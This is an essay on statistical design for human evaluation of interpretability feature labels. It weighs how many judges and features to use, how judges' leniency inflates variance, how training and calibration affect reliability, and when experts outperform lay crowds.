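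Both rules need some care when applied to interpretability. Beating coin tosses is easy when judges tend to say yes. Kissane and colleagues' judges accepted features in GPT-2 Small 80 percent of the time. If judges accepted labels at random at that rate, five of them would all accept a given label about a third of the time, and it would take 14 judges to bring the chance of unanimous acceptance below 5 percent. The number of labels also matters, since coin-tossing panels of five would unanimously accept about three labels out of a hundred.

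Requiring unanimity also rejects good labels. If each judge accepts a good label 87 percent of the time, all five judges on a panel will accept it only half the time, and all seven on a larger panel only 38 percent of the time. A majority of five would accept it 98 percent of the time. A unanimity rule makes sense for an existence claim about one feature, because rejecting some good candidates does little harm. But it would badly underestimate the share of features that are interpretable.

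### When disagreement is the result

A researcher may want to know whether a label divides its judges, rather than treat disagreement as error, the approach taken so far. For example, some judges may take "cats" to describe a feature's input and others its output. If half of them rate the label 5 and half rate it 1, the average of 3 describes nobody's opinion. More judges then help show how the ratings are distributed.

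Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied how many annotators are needed to measure polarization reliably in ratings of toxic language and hate speech. Their measure is near 0 when the ratings have one peak and near 1 when they have two separate peaks of similar height. They wanted to know how much of the polarization came from differences between groups of annotators, such as men and women. To test the measure's stability, they repeatedly drew annotator samples of different sizes and recorded how much the result varied between samples.

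The results became more stable with more annotators per item, but the gains were small beyond about 20. Some variation remained even in much larger samples, which Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos attribute to noise in the data. They conclude that 20 annotators are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate.

The evidence for 20 annotators is thin. Only two of the four datasets had far more than 20 annotators per item (about 70 in one and 123 in the other), and both came from the same project on the safety of chatbot conversations. Most items in those two were hardly polarized. Twenty is also where a curve flattens, so whether it is enough depends on how much precision a study needs. If half of 20 judges take a label one way, the estimate for all readers still has a 95 percent margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

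Panels of three or five are too small to detect a minority of readers who understand a label differently from the rest. If 30 percent of readers do, a panel of five will include at most one of them about half the time, and a single dissenter is hard to tell from a careless judge. A panel of 20 would include at least two of them more than 99 percent of the time, but it would still include no one from a 10 percent minority about one time in eight.

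Pooling verdicts from many items doesn't solve the problem. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that two comments can divide the same groups in opposite directions. If women find one comment toxic and men find the other toxic, combining the comments gives both groups the same mixture of ratings and hides their disagreement.

Twenty judges for every feature would be expensive, so it makes sense to concentrate them where opinions are likely to differ. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests this after testing whether a model could predict disagreement from the item alone. The model's predictions correlated only moderately with the variation in ratings, and it often underestimated disagreement on items where people held opposing views. A team could instead start with three judges and add more wherever they split. But if 30 percent of readers understand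 a label differently from the rest, three judges will still agree 37 percent of the time, and in those cases the team would not find out that the label was ambiguous.

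## Is it better to add judges or to add features?

A team that can collect 400 verdicts could ask one judge to score 400 features, five judges to score the same 80, or twenty judges to score the same 20. Using more judges makes each feature's score more reliable, but leaves fewer features to represent the thousands in the network. The best split depends on how much judges differ, how much features differ, and whether the goal is an overall average or a score for each feature.

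### Splitting 400 verdicts

Suppose the study reports an average, such as how good a method's explanations typically are. In a crossed design, k judges all score the same N features, and the average of their scores has the variance

variance of the average = σ²(r)/N + σ²(c)/k + σ²(v)/(Nk)

The first term comes from luck in the choice of features, since a sample may contain more good explanations than usual. The second comes from luck in the choice of judges, who may be unusually strict or generous. The third covers everything else. The square root of their sum is the standard error, which is how far the study's average would typically fall from the average that an unlimited number of similar judges would give to all the features.

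As an example, let σ²(r) be 1.0, σ²(c) 0.1 and σ²(v) 0.5.

| Judges | Features | Variance from features | Variance from leniency | Variance from the rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.1000 | 0.00125 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.00125 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 | 0.00125 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.0250 | 0.0100 | 0.00125 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 0.24 |

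With one judge, nearly all the uncertainty is about whether that judge is typical, while with 20 judges, nearly all of it is about whether the 20 features are typical. The remaining source of variance doesn't change, because the total number of verdicts is the same in both cases.

The standard error is smallest when features and leniency contribute equally, which happens at

k = √[400 × σ²(c)/σ²(r)] = √40 ≈ 6.3

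The best design therefore has about six judges and 67 features. Researchers don't need to match these numbers exactly, because any number of judges from four to ten gives a standard error below 0.2. With four times as many verdicts, the best numbers of judges and features would both double.

The answer depends on how much judges differ in leniency. If σ²(c) were only 0.01, two judges would be best. In the Manifestation Unit study, leniency accounted for roughly 0.41 of the variance and real differences between explanations for only 0.066. If only the average score mattered, the best use of 400 verdicts there would be about 50 judges and eight explanations. Few teams would choose that design, but by the same calculation, having the study's nine judges score many more explanations would not have made the average much more precise.

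Judges also cost money to find and train. *Power contours* (2019), a paper on planning psychology experiments, describes a tool that expresses the cost of recruiting each participant as a number of trials. Suppose training a judge costs as much as 100 verdicts and the team can afford the equivalent of 900 verdicts. The best number of judges is then four or five, compared with nine or ten if training were free.

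All of this applies to an average over features. A team that instead wants to find the badly labelled features needs a reliable score for each one, and can use the Spearman–Brown formula to choose how many judges to use. With the variances in the example, a feature's score has a reliability of 0.63 with one judge and 0.89 when averaged over five.

### Giving each judge different features

In a nested design, the five judges would score 80 different features each, so the study would cover 400 features instead of 80. The variance of the average becomes

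σ²(r)/400 + σ²(c)/5 + σ²(v)/400

and the standard error falls from 0.18 to 0.15. Leniency contributes as much as before, since there are still only five judges, but luck in the choice of features contributes a fifth as much.

The drawback is that no feature has two verdicts, so the researchers can't measure how well the judges agree about individual features. If they assign features at random, they can still detect differences in leniency by comparing the judges' averages. In the example, those averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.14 if all five judges were equally strict. But if one explanation gets a 5 and another gets a 2, the researchers can't tell whether the explanations differ in quality or the judges had unusual views of them. The scores would look the same if σ²(r) were 0.5 and σ²(v) were 1.0, although a second judge would then agree with the first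 much less often.

A shared subset of features solves most of this problem. All five judges could score the same 40 features, and each could score another 40 that no other judge sees. This takes 400 verdicts, covers 240 features and gives a standard error of 0.17, which is lower than in the fully crossed design. The shared features provide an estimate of agreement. This seems the best default for most studies that report an average. Judges shouldn't know which features they share, because they may take more care over those.

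### The smaller sample sets a limit

Adding judges hardly helps a study with too few features. With 20 features, 20 judges give a standard error of 0.24, and an unlimited number of judges would lower it only to 0.22. A study with one judge gains little from adding features beyond 400, since its standard error would stay at 0.32 even with a million.

Psychologists who study language have faced this problem too. They used to ask a sample of people to read a sample of words, then test statistically whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words. Edmund Coleman criticised this practice in 1964, and in 1973 Herbert Clark called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because the analysis treated the chosen words as the only ones that mattered.

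The same mistake could occur in a study of features. Suppose 30 judges score ten features from an early layer of a network and ten from a late layer, and the two layers are equally interpretable. The ten early features may happen to be a little clearer, and all 30 judges will notice. With the variances used above, a test that treated only the judges as a sample would produce a significant difference nearly 80 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found similar error rates in simulated language experiments. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one of the two samples gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

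According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), researchers can treat features as a sample even if they didn't draw them at random, as long as they could have chosen others. But the result then applies only to the kind of feature they could have chosen. In the medical search study, those were features with high automatic scores.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give a parallel case from clinical psychology. A researcher who compares two treatments for depression wants the result to hold for other patients and other therapists. If three therapists treat hundreds of patients, the study may show only that those three are good at their jobs. In a nested study of explanations, judges correspond to the therapists.

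In Kissane and colleagues' study of attention layers, the random choice of 360 features gives the acceptance rate a standard error of about two percentage points. If acceptance rates also varied between pairs of judges with a standard deviation of five points, the total standard error would be about 5.4 points. Doubling the number of features would reduce it to 5.2, while adding a second pair of judges scoring the same features would reduce it to about 4.1.

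The limit also applies to statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. *Power contours*, citing 2014 work by the psychologist Jacob Westfall and colleagues, explains that in crossed designs the number of stimuli and the differences between them cap the power, even with infinitely many participants. For example, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) estimates the power to detect two effects on speech production, semantic interference (related meanings slow speakers down) and phonological facilitation (similar sounds speed them up).

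| Effect and setting | 20 items | 40 items | 90 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, laboratory | Above 80% with 45 people | Above 80% with 45 people | Above 80% with 45 people |
| Semantic, online | Below 60% even with 96 people | 80% with 55–60 people | Above 80% with 45 people |
| Phonological, laboratory | Never reaches 80% | Never reaches 80% | 80% with about 25 people |
| Phonological, online | Well below 80% even with 96 people | Well below 80% even with 96 people | 80% with about 80 people |

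For phonological facilitation in the laboratory, testing 25 people on 90 items worked better than testing any number of people on 40. But 20 items were enough for semantic interference in the laboratory, so there is no universal minimum number of items. Extra items help most when an effect varies a lot from item to item.

A study can also need many judges and many items. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems from more than 1,900 people. The researchers then checked how much data they needed to reach a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from the full data. About 100 people were enough to rank seven systems, and about 200 to rank five. With 200 people, either ranking took about 1,000 sentences.

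Five systems probably needed more people than seven because of the 0.95 target. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation to 0.90, below the target, while the same swap in a ranking of seven lowers it only to 0.96. The totals of 200 people and 1,000 sentences also cover ten languages. That is about 20 people and 100 sentences per language, which is much closer to what an interpretability team could manage.

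New features matter in replications too. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original study. A second laboratory that asks new judges about the same 30 features can find out whether the first judges were typical, but not whether the features were.

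### Keeping track of who gave each verdict

An analysis can allow for differences between judges only if the data show which judge gave each verdict. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In their main dataset, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

The study simulated a comparison between two AI models by repeatedly drawing ratings from this dataset. Some ratings served as the human reference, and a second draw of raters supplied the good model's answers. The worse model's answers were drawn the same way, but 30 percent of them were then changed at random. A sound test should detect that the good model matches the human reference better.

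One version of the simulation drew a group of raters and used the same group for every conversation, so a strict rater was strict throughout. The other drew new raters for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 with new raters and 0.045 with the same raters, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value estimates how often a difference this large would appear if the models were equally good.) When the worse model had only 20 percent of its answers altered, the difference was significant at 25,000 ratings with new raters, but not even at 50,000 with the same raters.

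The variance formula explains the gap. An analysis that treats every verdict as coming from a new judge divides the variance from leniency by the number of verdicts instead of the number of judges. With five judges and 80 features, the standard error would be 0.12 instead of 0.18. A 95 percent confidence interval based on the smaller figure would miss the true average about one time in five, instead of one in twenty.

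Keeping track of raters also increased the number needed per item, at least on some measures. On Pandita and colleagues' measure that compared the whole spread of answers rather than the majority verdict, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. In a second dataset, each group of people had rated a batch of 20 social media comments for toxicity. When the simulation kept the batches together, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 1,000.

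For accuracy, which uses the majority verdict, the best number of raters stayed at 40 for the conversations and at one for the comments, although the comments needed five times as many ratings in total. These numbers are rough, since chance may have influenced which panel size came out best. The researchers tried 15 sizes from 1 to 100 and reported the one with the lowest p-value.

I doubt that 40 or 100 raters per item is a useful target for feature labels. People disagree about safety and offensiveness partly because they have different values, and that disagreement is part of what studies of those topics measure. Whether a feature fires on a passage has a correct answer, so most disagreement about it is error, and extra judges add little once a few accurate ones have answered. Ratings of plausibility are more subjective, so larger panels may help there.

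The simulated studies also compared two models on the same items, which removes most of the random variation from the choice of items. With 100 raters per conversation, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. Ten features would be far too few to estimate the average quality of an SAE's labels. In the earlier example, ten features would give a standard error of at least 0.32, however many judges scored them.

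The need to record who gave each verdict still applies here, because it depends on arithmetic, not on what is being rated. Researchers can publish an anonymous code for each judge with almost no extra work.

### Choosing both numbers from a pilot

Oikarinen and colleagues used a pilot in their study of vision neurons to decide how many people should mark each image and how many images to use for each neuron. They scored each explanation by its correlation with the neuron's activations. Paying three crowd workers to mark all 50,000 images in the dataset would have cost about $600 per explanation.

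The design changed between the paper's first version and the one published as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) at a computer vision conference. The 13 percent error rate and the two workers per image come from the first version.

| | First version (2025) | Published version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 neurons, 300 images, 9 workers per image | 10 neurons, 600 images each, 9 workers per image |
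| Workers' error rate | 13% | About 23% |
| Saving from choosing images well | About 30 times | About 13 times |
| Saving from pooling marks well | About 5 times | About 3 times |
| Main study, per explanation | 90 images, 2 workers per image | 180 images, 3 workers per image |
| Cost per explanation | $0.72 | $2.16 |
| Expected error in the correlation | 12–16% | 20–25% |

In both versions, the main study covered 1,000 explanations, five for each of 200 neurons.

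The first saving comes from importance sampling. A random sample might miss a rare concept, so the researchers showed more of the images where the neuron was active and an image-recognition model, SigLIP, detected the concept. To correct for this, they gave those images less weight, so that an image ten times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample counts a tenth as much. In the published version, they also drew a fifth of the images uniformly, in case SigLIP had missed something.

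Importance sampling works very well when SigLIP can detect the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, it cut the average error from 68 to 9 percent for neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected little better than chance, the error was 27 percent with either kind of sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues report an average saving of about 13 times, but the saving is likely to be much smaller for the unusual concepts on which researchers most need human judgment.

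The second saving comes from pooling the workers' marks with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. If each worker errs with probability η, then

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × [(1 − η)/η]^(yes marks − no marks)

With an error rate of 23 percent, each worker's yes multiplies the odds that the concept is present by about 3.3, and each no divides them by the same amount. Suppose the concept appears in 5 percent of images. If two of three workers say yes, the probability that it is present is 15 percent, and if all three say yes, it is 66 percent. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases.

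The researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior. This reduced the expected error from 25 to 20 percent in the published version, but it combines a model's estimate with the workers' marks. If SigLIP's estimate is 50 percent, two yes marks out of three give the concept a probability of 77 percent instead of 15.

Using SigLIP as the prior can favour an explanation method that also relies on SigLIP. The winning method, Linear Explanations, learned its explanations from SigLIP's labels. On one of the two networks, its average correlation was 0.102 with the constant prior, compared with 0.093 for a rival method, CLIP-Dissect. With SigLIP as the prior, the figures were 0.245 and 0.157. Linear Explanations came first either way, but some of its larger lead may be due to SigLIP supplying both the labels and the prior.

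*Beyond Top Activations* chose its final design by drawing smaller sets of workers and images from the pilot and comparing the resulting correlations with those from the dataset's own labels. The paper reports that using fewer workers per image and more images worked better on small budgets, while using more workers worked better on larger ones. At about $2.20 per explanation, three workers and 180 images were among the best choices under both kinds of prior.

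The first pilot probably underestimated the error rate, because it covered only five neurons and the researchers had picked ones with clear concepts. The error rate was much higher in the larger pilot, so the expected error in the correlation rose even though the budget had tripled. If workers err independently 23 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 13 percent of the time, which is no better than a single worker seemed to do in the first pilot. Workers may also have been less careful in the larger pilot, but more judges per image would not have corrected for the unrepresentative neurons in the first.

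Agreement was lower still in the main study, where many explanations were less clear than a dataset label. Fleiss' kappa was 0.395 in the published pilot, but 0.274 and 0.191 for the two networks in the main study. Some explanations, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were impossible to apply. Three authors also marked 150 images for each pilot neuron, and their kappa was 0.774. Much of the crowd's disagreement in the pilot therefore came from the workers, not the images.

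Even with workers this noisy, the published study would probably have gained more from extra neurons than from extra workers. With the constant prior, the winning method's average correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.126, with a standard error of 0.011. Since the study tested 100 neurons, this implies that individual neurons' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the pilot's expected error of 25 percent carries over, measurement error accounts for about an eighth of the variance in those scores. Eliminating measurement error on the same 100 neurons would therefore lower the standard error only to about 0.010. Testing 200 neurons with 90 images each would lower it to about 0.008 for the same total pay to workers.

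## Can training reduce the number of judges needed?

Training can reduce the number of judges needed by making each judge more reliable. If it raises the reliability of a single judge from 0.40 to 0.60, a panel needs three judges instead of six to reach 0.80. Written rules and practice can improve reliability when judges disagree because they look at different evidence or apply different standards, but they can also teach every judge the same mistake.

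### How content analysts train judges

Content analysts put their rules in a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples. For feature labels, it might explain what counts as a match between a label and a text. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, recommend a sequence of practice and tests that works roughly like this:

1. The researchers write the codebook and explain it to the judges.
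2. The judges separately code a few practice items, ideally ones from outside the study.
3. Everyone discusses the disagreements, and the researchers rewrite the rules that caused them. They repeat this until agreement looks adequate.
4. The judges take a pilot test on about 30 representative items without consulting each other. If agreement is too low, they go back to practising.
5. During the main study, the judges independently code a shared random sample of at least 50 items or 10 percent of the total. The paper reports the agreement on this sample.

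Early practice rounds test both the judges and the wording of the scale they use. *Development and preliminary inter-rater reliability of the new PROOF tool* describes a scale for checking how well therapists follow a treatment for depression. In the first of three practice rounds, five raters each scored 12 therapy sessions, and the team reworded the scale based on the raters' discussion.

The final test matters because judges can easily pass a pilot by luck. Suppose two judges each accept half of the features and their true kappa is 0.70. On 30 features, they would score 0.80 or higher about a third of the time. If they retrained without improving and took three such tests, they would pass at least one of them more than two thirds of the time. Lombard and colleagues allow researchers to include the pilot items in the final sample if the pilot went well, but this seems unwise because it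 selects for lucky results.

Judges' standards can also drift during a long study, for instance if they become stricter after seeing many good labels. Clinical trials guard against this with supervision. In *Concentrated Exposure Therapy vs Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, raters took an online course, practised on patients, and passed a competency exam before they began, then had regular supervision throughout the trial. Their ICC was 0.85 (95 percent interval 0.63 to 0.96).

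A team could check for drift by showing each judge 20 of the early features again near the end. If the differences between a judge's two scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average change has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the check would detect a half-point drift more often than not. Showing features in random order makes any drift affect all methods or layers about equally.

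### Why agreement after discussion doesn't count

Suppose two judges separately rate 40 features and disagree on ten. If they discuss those ten until they agree, their agreement rises from 75 to 100 percent. But two new judges with the same codebook would probably still disagree on about ten features, because they did not hear the discussion. The first two judges may also have settled their disagreements by deferring to the more senior one.

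Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, therefore wants judges to work from identical written instructions and nothing else. He warns that agreement becomes deceptively high when researchers:

- choose close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result
- train judges thoroughly but don't document the training
- let judges discuss how to interpret the instructions
- settle uncertain cases by consensus

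Several of these usually apply to authors who judge features for their own paper, since they have often spent months discussing what counts as a good feature.

Judges can still discuss practice items, as long as the researchers write every resulting decision into the codebook before the reliability test. They can also discuss their disagreements after the test to settle the final data, but the paper should report how often they agreed before that discussion.

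Content analyses often gave readers too little information to check this. Lombard and colleagues reviewed 200 content analyses from 1994 to 1998, of which 137 reported reliability. Fifteen of the 137 stated that judges had discussed specific items while coding the reliability sample. Eighty-six percent did not report how much training the judges had received.

### What training did for clinical raters

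Much of the evidence on training comes from the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, on which clinicians score symptoms such as low mood and insomnia. In *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009), two raters separately interviewed each of 30 patients on the same day. In a third of the interviews, the raters were new to the scale. In another third, they were experienced but had not calibrated their scoring, and in the rest they were experienced and had calibrated it. The intervals below are rough estimates that assume ten patients per group.

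| Raters | ICC | 95% interval | Judges needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced and calibrated | 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.98 | 1 |
| New to the scale | 0.77 | 0.33 to 0.93 | 3 |
| Experienced but not calibrated | 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.86 | 8 |

Calibration probably helped the experienced raters, although the groups saw different patients and may have differed in other ways. The study concludes that experienced raters without calibration were less reliable than beginners, but with so few patients, that difference could easily be due to chance.

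The study is more useful for its account of why raters disagreed. Independent assessors watched the interviews, read the raters' reasons and picked the main cause of each discrepancy:

- In 39 percent of cases, the raters interpreted the same information differently.
- In 30 percent, they had obtained different information because they asked different questions.
- In 27 percent, they used different criteria for a score.
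- In 4 percent, they noticed or remembered different things.

Calibrated raters disagreed about criteria significantly less often than the other groups did. They apparently learned shared scoring rules from calibration, but they still had to make difficult judgments about individual patients.

In a larger study, *Improving the Accuracy and Reliability of Ratings on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, Kølbæk, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained 110 staff with very different backgrounds from Danish psychiatric hospitals over three days. The staff scored one recorded interview without instruction, watched an hour-long introduction, and then scored five more interviews, each followed by a video explaining the correct scores. The researchers randomised the order of the interviews across eight groups, so that the improvement could not be due to an easy final patient.

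A person counted as accurate if they scored within one point of the correct score on all 17 questions and within six points on the total. Forty-three percent met this standard before training, and 70 percent met it on the last interview. The lowest agreement on any question rose from an AC1 of 0.47 to 0.74, though the question with the lowest agreement was different before and after.

The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. It also didn't test whether the improvement lasted. Previous experience with the scale was not associated with accuracy at the start, so people who have looked at many features may still need training. Staff rated their own skill at 5 out of 10 before the course and 8 afterwards, but 30 percent still missed the accuracy target.

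Clear instructions may provide much of the benefit of a training course. *The new GRID Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression demonstrates excellent inter-rater reliability* (Tabuse, Kalali and colleagues, 2007) tested a version of the Hamilton scale with standardised, explicit scoring rules and found excellent reliability among both experienced and inexperienced raters, before and after training.

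Training can make a much bigger difference when raters start with almost no common standard. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of how to assess doctors' teaching, the raters' ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. If both figures are for a single rater, a reliability of 0.80 would have required 96 raters before training and three afterwards.

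Personnel psychologists use a similar method, called frame-of-reference training, for people who assess employees. Trainees learn what each level of performance looks like, score practice examples, and compare their scores with those of experts. A 1994 meta-analysis by David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. A larger meta-analysis by Sylvia Roch and colleagues in 2012 found a smaller but still substantial improvement of 0.50. Accuracy in these studies usually means closeness to the experts' scores.

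Some questions may need much more training than others. Before publishing the DSM-5, its 2013 manual of mental disorders, the American Psychiatric Association tested the new diagnoses in ordinary clinics. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way. Their agreement on whether a patient had the disorder, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. These kappas aren't comparable with the ICCs, which measure agreement on how severe a patient's depression is. But differences this large are a reason to spend most of the training time on the questions with the lowest agreement.

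### Three weeks of training and a kappa of 0.5

Mei and colleagues trained judges for their survey of human evaluation, with modest results. Two authors refined the codebook over four rounds, coding five papers each time. Three other contributors then trained for three weeks. They met to go through the codebook, independently coded ten papers, discussed their differences one to one with the lead authors, and coded five more papers.

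The contributors reached 73 percent agreement. On the final five papers, Mei and colleagues compared each contributor's answers with the lead authors' consensus. The average kappa was 0.51 for yes-or-no questions, 0.52 for multiple-choice questions with one answer, and 0.46 for those with several. (A sample methods paragraph later in the same paper gives 0.54 for yes-or-no questions and 0.25 to 0.3 for multiple choice.)

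Most of the yes-or-no questions asked only whether a paper mentioned something, such as the judges' pay. Deciding whether a label is specific enough seems harder, so an interpretability team shouldn't expect a few meetings to produce near-perfect agreement. The paper gives no agreement figures for the first ten papers, so it is unclear how much the three weeks helped. Five papers are also a small test, even with 31 questions each, because one confusing paper can cause many disagreements.

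After training, each person coded different papers, and one lead author checked 105 of the papers the others had coded. If 0.51 is roughly the reliability of one coder's answers, a second coder for every paper would have raised it to about 0.68. Random mistakes matter less for the survey's overall percentages, because they partly cancel out over 284 papers.

### When training teaches a shared mistake

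The standard for Mei and colleagues' contributors was the lead authors' consensus, and the standard for the Danish hospital staff was a consensus of eight trained raters. Both groups of trainees may have learned to agree with their trainers without becoming more accurate. If interpretability researchers prefer simple labels, they could pass that preference on to every judge they train.

Training judges to share the authors' preferences can make a panel less accurate even as its members agree more. Suppose that before training, 30 percent of the variance in a judge's scores comes from the real quality of the labels and 70 percent from errors that other judges don't share. Training then replaces more than half of those errors with the authors' preferences, so 30 percent of the variance still comes from quality, but 40 percent is now shared error and 30 percent is individual error.

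| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one judge | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| One judge's correlation with the truth | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ten judges' correlation with the truth | 0.90 | 0.64 |

One judge is exactly as accurate as before training, but a panel of ten is much less accurate than it was. A team that looked only at reliability would conclude that it needs far fewer judges.

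A written convention at least makes the claim reproducible. If a codebook counts a label as correct when it fits 18 of 20 texts, outsiders can apply that rule or argue that it is too generous, which they can't do with an author's unwritten sense of a good label. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* distinguishes external reliability, which means that people who didn't help write the codebook can replicate the coding, from internal reliability, which covers only the team that wrote it. Interpretability researchers who want others to rely on their verdicts should aim for external reliability. They could give the codebook to two people from another lab, without further explanation, and check whether those two agree with each other and with the original judges.

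Judges can consistently apply a convention that is wrong, so the team also needs some items with known answers. Before and after training, judges could predict whether features will fire on new texts. If they only agree more after training, they may just have learned the team's preferences, but if they also predict better, the training has probably taught them something about features.

### Writing rules for a feature rubric

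The rubric that Bricken and colleagues used leaves a lot to the judge's discretion. For example, it doesn't define what earns a 1, a 2 or a 3 for specificity, so two judges could easily score the same label differently.

More detailed rules could settle several such disagreements in advance:

| Where judges could differ | A rule that would help |
|---|---|
| Which activations they look at | Everyone reads the same 20 texts, spread evenly across the feature's range of activation |
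| Whether the label describes the input or the output | Give separate scores for what makes the feature fire and what it does to the model's text |
| How many exceptions a label can have | Give 5 for consistency if the label fits at least 19 of the 20 texts, 4 if it fits 17 or 18, and so on |
| How specific a label must be | Show similar texts on which the feature doesn't fire, and give 3 only if the label excludes nearly all of them |
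| What "confident" means | Replace the confidence score with predictions about new texts |

For the DNA feature, the similar texts could include acronyms, so that the explanation "strings of capital letters" would lose points for specificity but "DNA" would not.

Some disagreements would remain. For example, judges may differ on whether a text about a dragon-themed casino counts as "fantasy games". The team can add a ruling to the codebook, but it will have to add more as other unusual texts come up.

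The depression study gives a rough idea of how many judges such rules could save. Different information and different criteria caused 57 percent of its disagreements, and those are the causes that rules about texts and scores address. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.40 and the rules remove 57 percent of the error variance, reliability becomes

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.43) ≈ 0.61

and the panel needs three judges instead of six for a reliability of 0.80. This is optimistic, because the 57 percent counts disagreements without regard to their size, and no codebook would prevent all of them. If the rules worked half as well, the panel would need five judges.

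Training reduces the number of judges needed most when judges start out unreliable. For the same target of 0.80, raising a single judge's reliability from 0.20 to 0.40 reduces the panel from sixteen judges to six, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.80 reduces the panel from three to one.

Whether a training course is worth the time depends on the number of features. Suppose training one judge takes as long as giving 100 verdicts and lets three judges replace six. With 40 features, as in Liu and colleagues' study, six untrained judges would need the time of 240 verdicts, and three trained ones would need 420. With 400 features, the figures would be 2,400 and 1,500. The two designs would take the same time at 100 features. Below that number, a team would do better to write clear rules, test them on a few practice features, and spend the rest of its budget on more judges.

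## Do experts and lay judges reach the same verdicts?

A team can recruit experts instead of training its judges. Experts and laypeople tend to reach similar verdicts about everyday things, such as the mood of a headline, but they can disagree badly when a verdict depends on distinctions that laypeople don't notice.

### What a judge can be an expert in

A person who judges features can be an expert in the concept a label names, in interpretability methods, or in the study's hypothesis.

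Expertise in the concept means knowing chemistry if the label names a reaction, or reading Hebrew if the label is "Hebrew". The five clinicians in the medical search study had this expertise. The two researchers who rated features for Liu and colleagues had expertise in methods, which includes knowing that a feature can have meanings that don't show up in its strongest activations. Some labels need both kinds of expertise, because a chemist who has never worked with features may trust the top examples too much, and an interpretability researcher may be unable to tell one reaction from another.

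Authors who judge features for their own paper, as in the studies by Bricken and colleagues and by Kissane and colleagues, are experts in the hypothesis. Their stake in the result may lead them to read an ambiguous feature generously. If they favour their own method, adding co-authors to the panel won't help, because the co-authors probably share that preference. None of the feature studies described so far measured the size of this bias. A team could estimate it by having authors and outsiders score the same features from several methods.

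Hiding where each item came from reduces the bias. Yao and colleagues work for the company whose skill package they tested, so they removed model names and other clues to the source from the outputs before anyone rated them. But authors can often recognise their own method's style of explanation, so outside judges are safer.

### Simple language tasks

The best-known evidence in favour of lay judges comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, repeated five language tasks that experts had already done, with ten workers labelling each item.

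In one task, workers rated how strongly 100 headlines expressed six emotions. One worker's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.42, compared with 0.58 for one expert. The average of four workers' ratings did as well as a single expert's. The number needed varied by emotion, from two workers for anger to nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, at 0.69 compared with the expert's 0.71, though Hogarth's formula suggests that about 15 would have been enough.

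The workers also did well on the other tasks. Their majority verdict on which of two events happened first was right 94 percent of the time. When they chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, they disagreed with the expert label only once, and in that case the expert label was wrong.

All of these tasks rely on an ordinary command of English, which the workers had, so pooling their answers mostly canceled out careless mistakes and differences in taste.

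### What a larger crowd cannot fix

Pooling works less well when laypeople lack the same piece of knowledge. If all the judges in a group share an error b, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, the average of k judges has

expected squared error = b² + σ²/k

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Suppose laypeople share an error of 0.5 points and have individual errors of 1 point, while experts share no error and have individual errors of 0.7 points. Four laypeople would typically be off by 0.71 points, about as much as one expert. But two experts would be off by only 0.49 points, and no number of laypeople could do better than 0.5. (Real experts share errors too, so their advantage may be smaller.)

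Suppose a feature labeled "Hebrew" also fires on Yiddish, which uses the same alphabet. People who read neither language would recognize the letters and accept the label. A hundred of them would agree almost perfectly and still miss a mistake that one Hebrew reader would notice. Giving judges a "can't tell" option wouldn't help much, because these judges don't know they are missing anything.

### Translations and summaries

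Machine translation is a good test of lay judges because professional translators can rate the same sentences. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines, in each of two language pairs.

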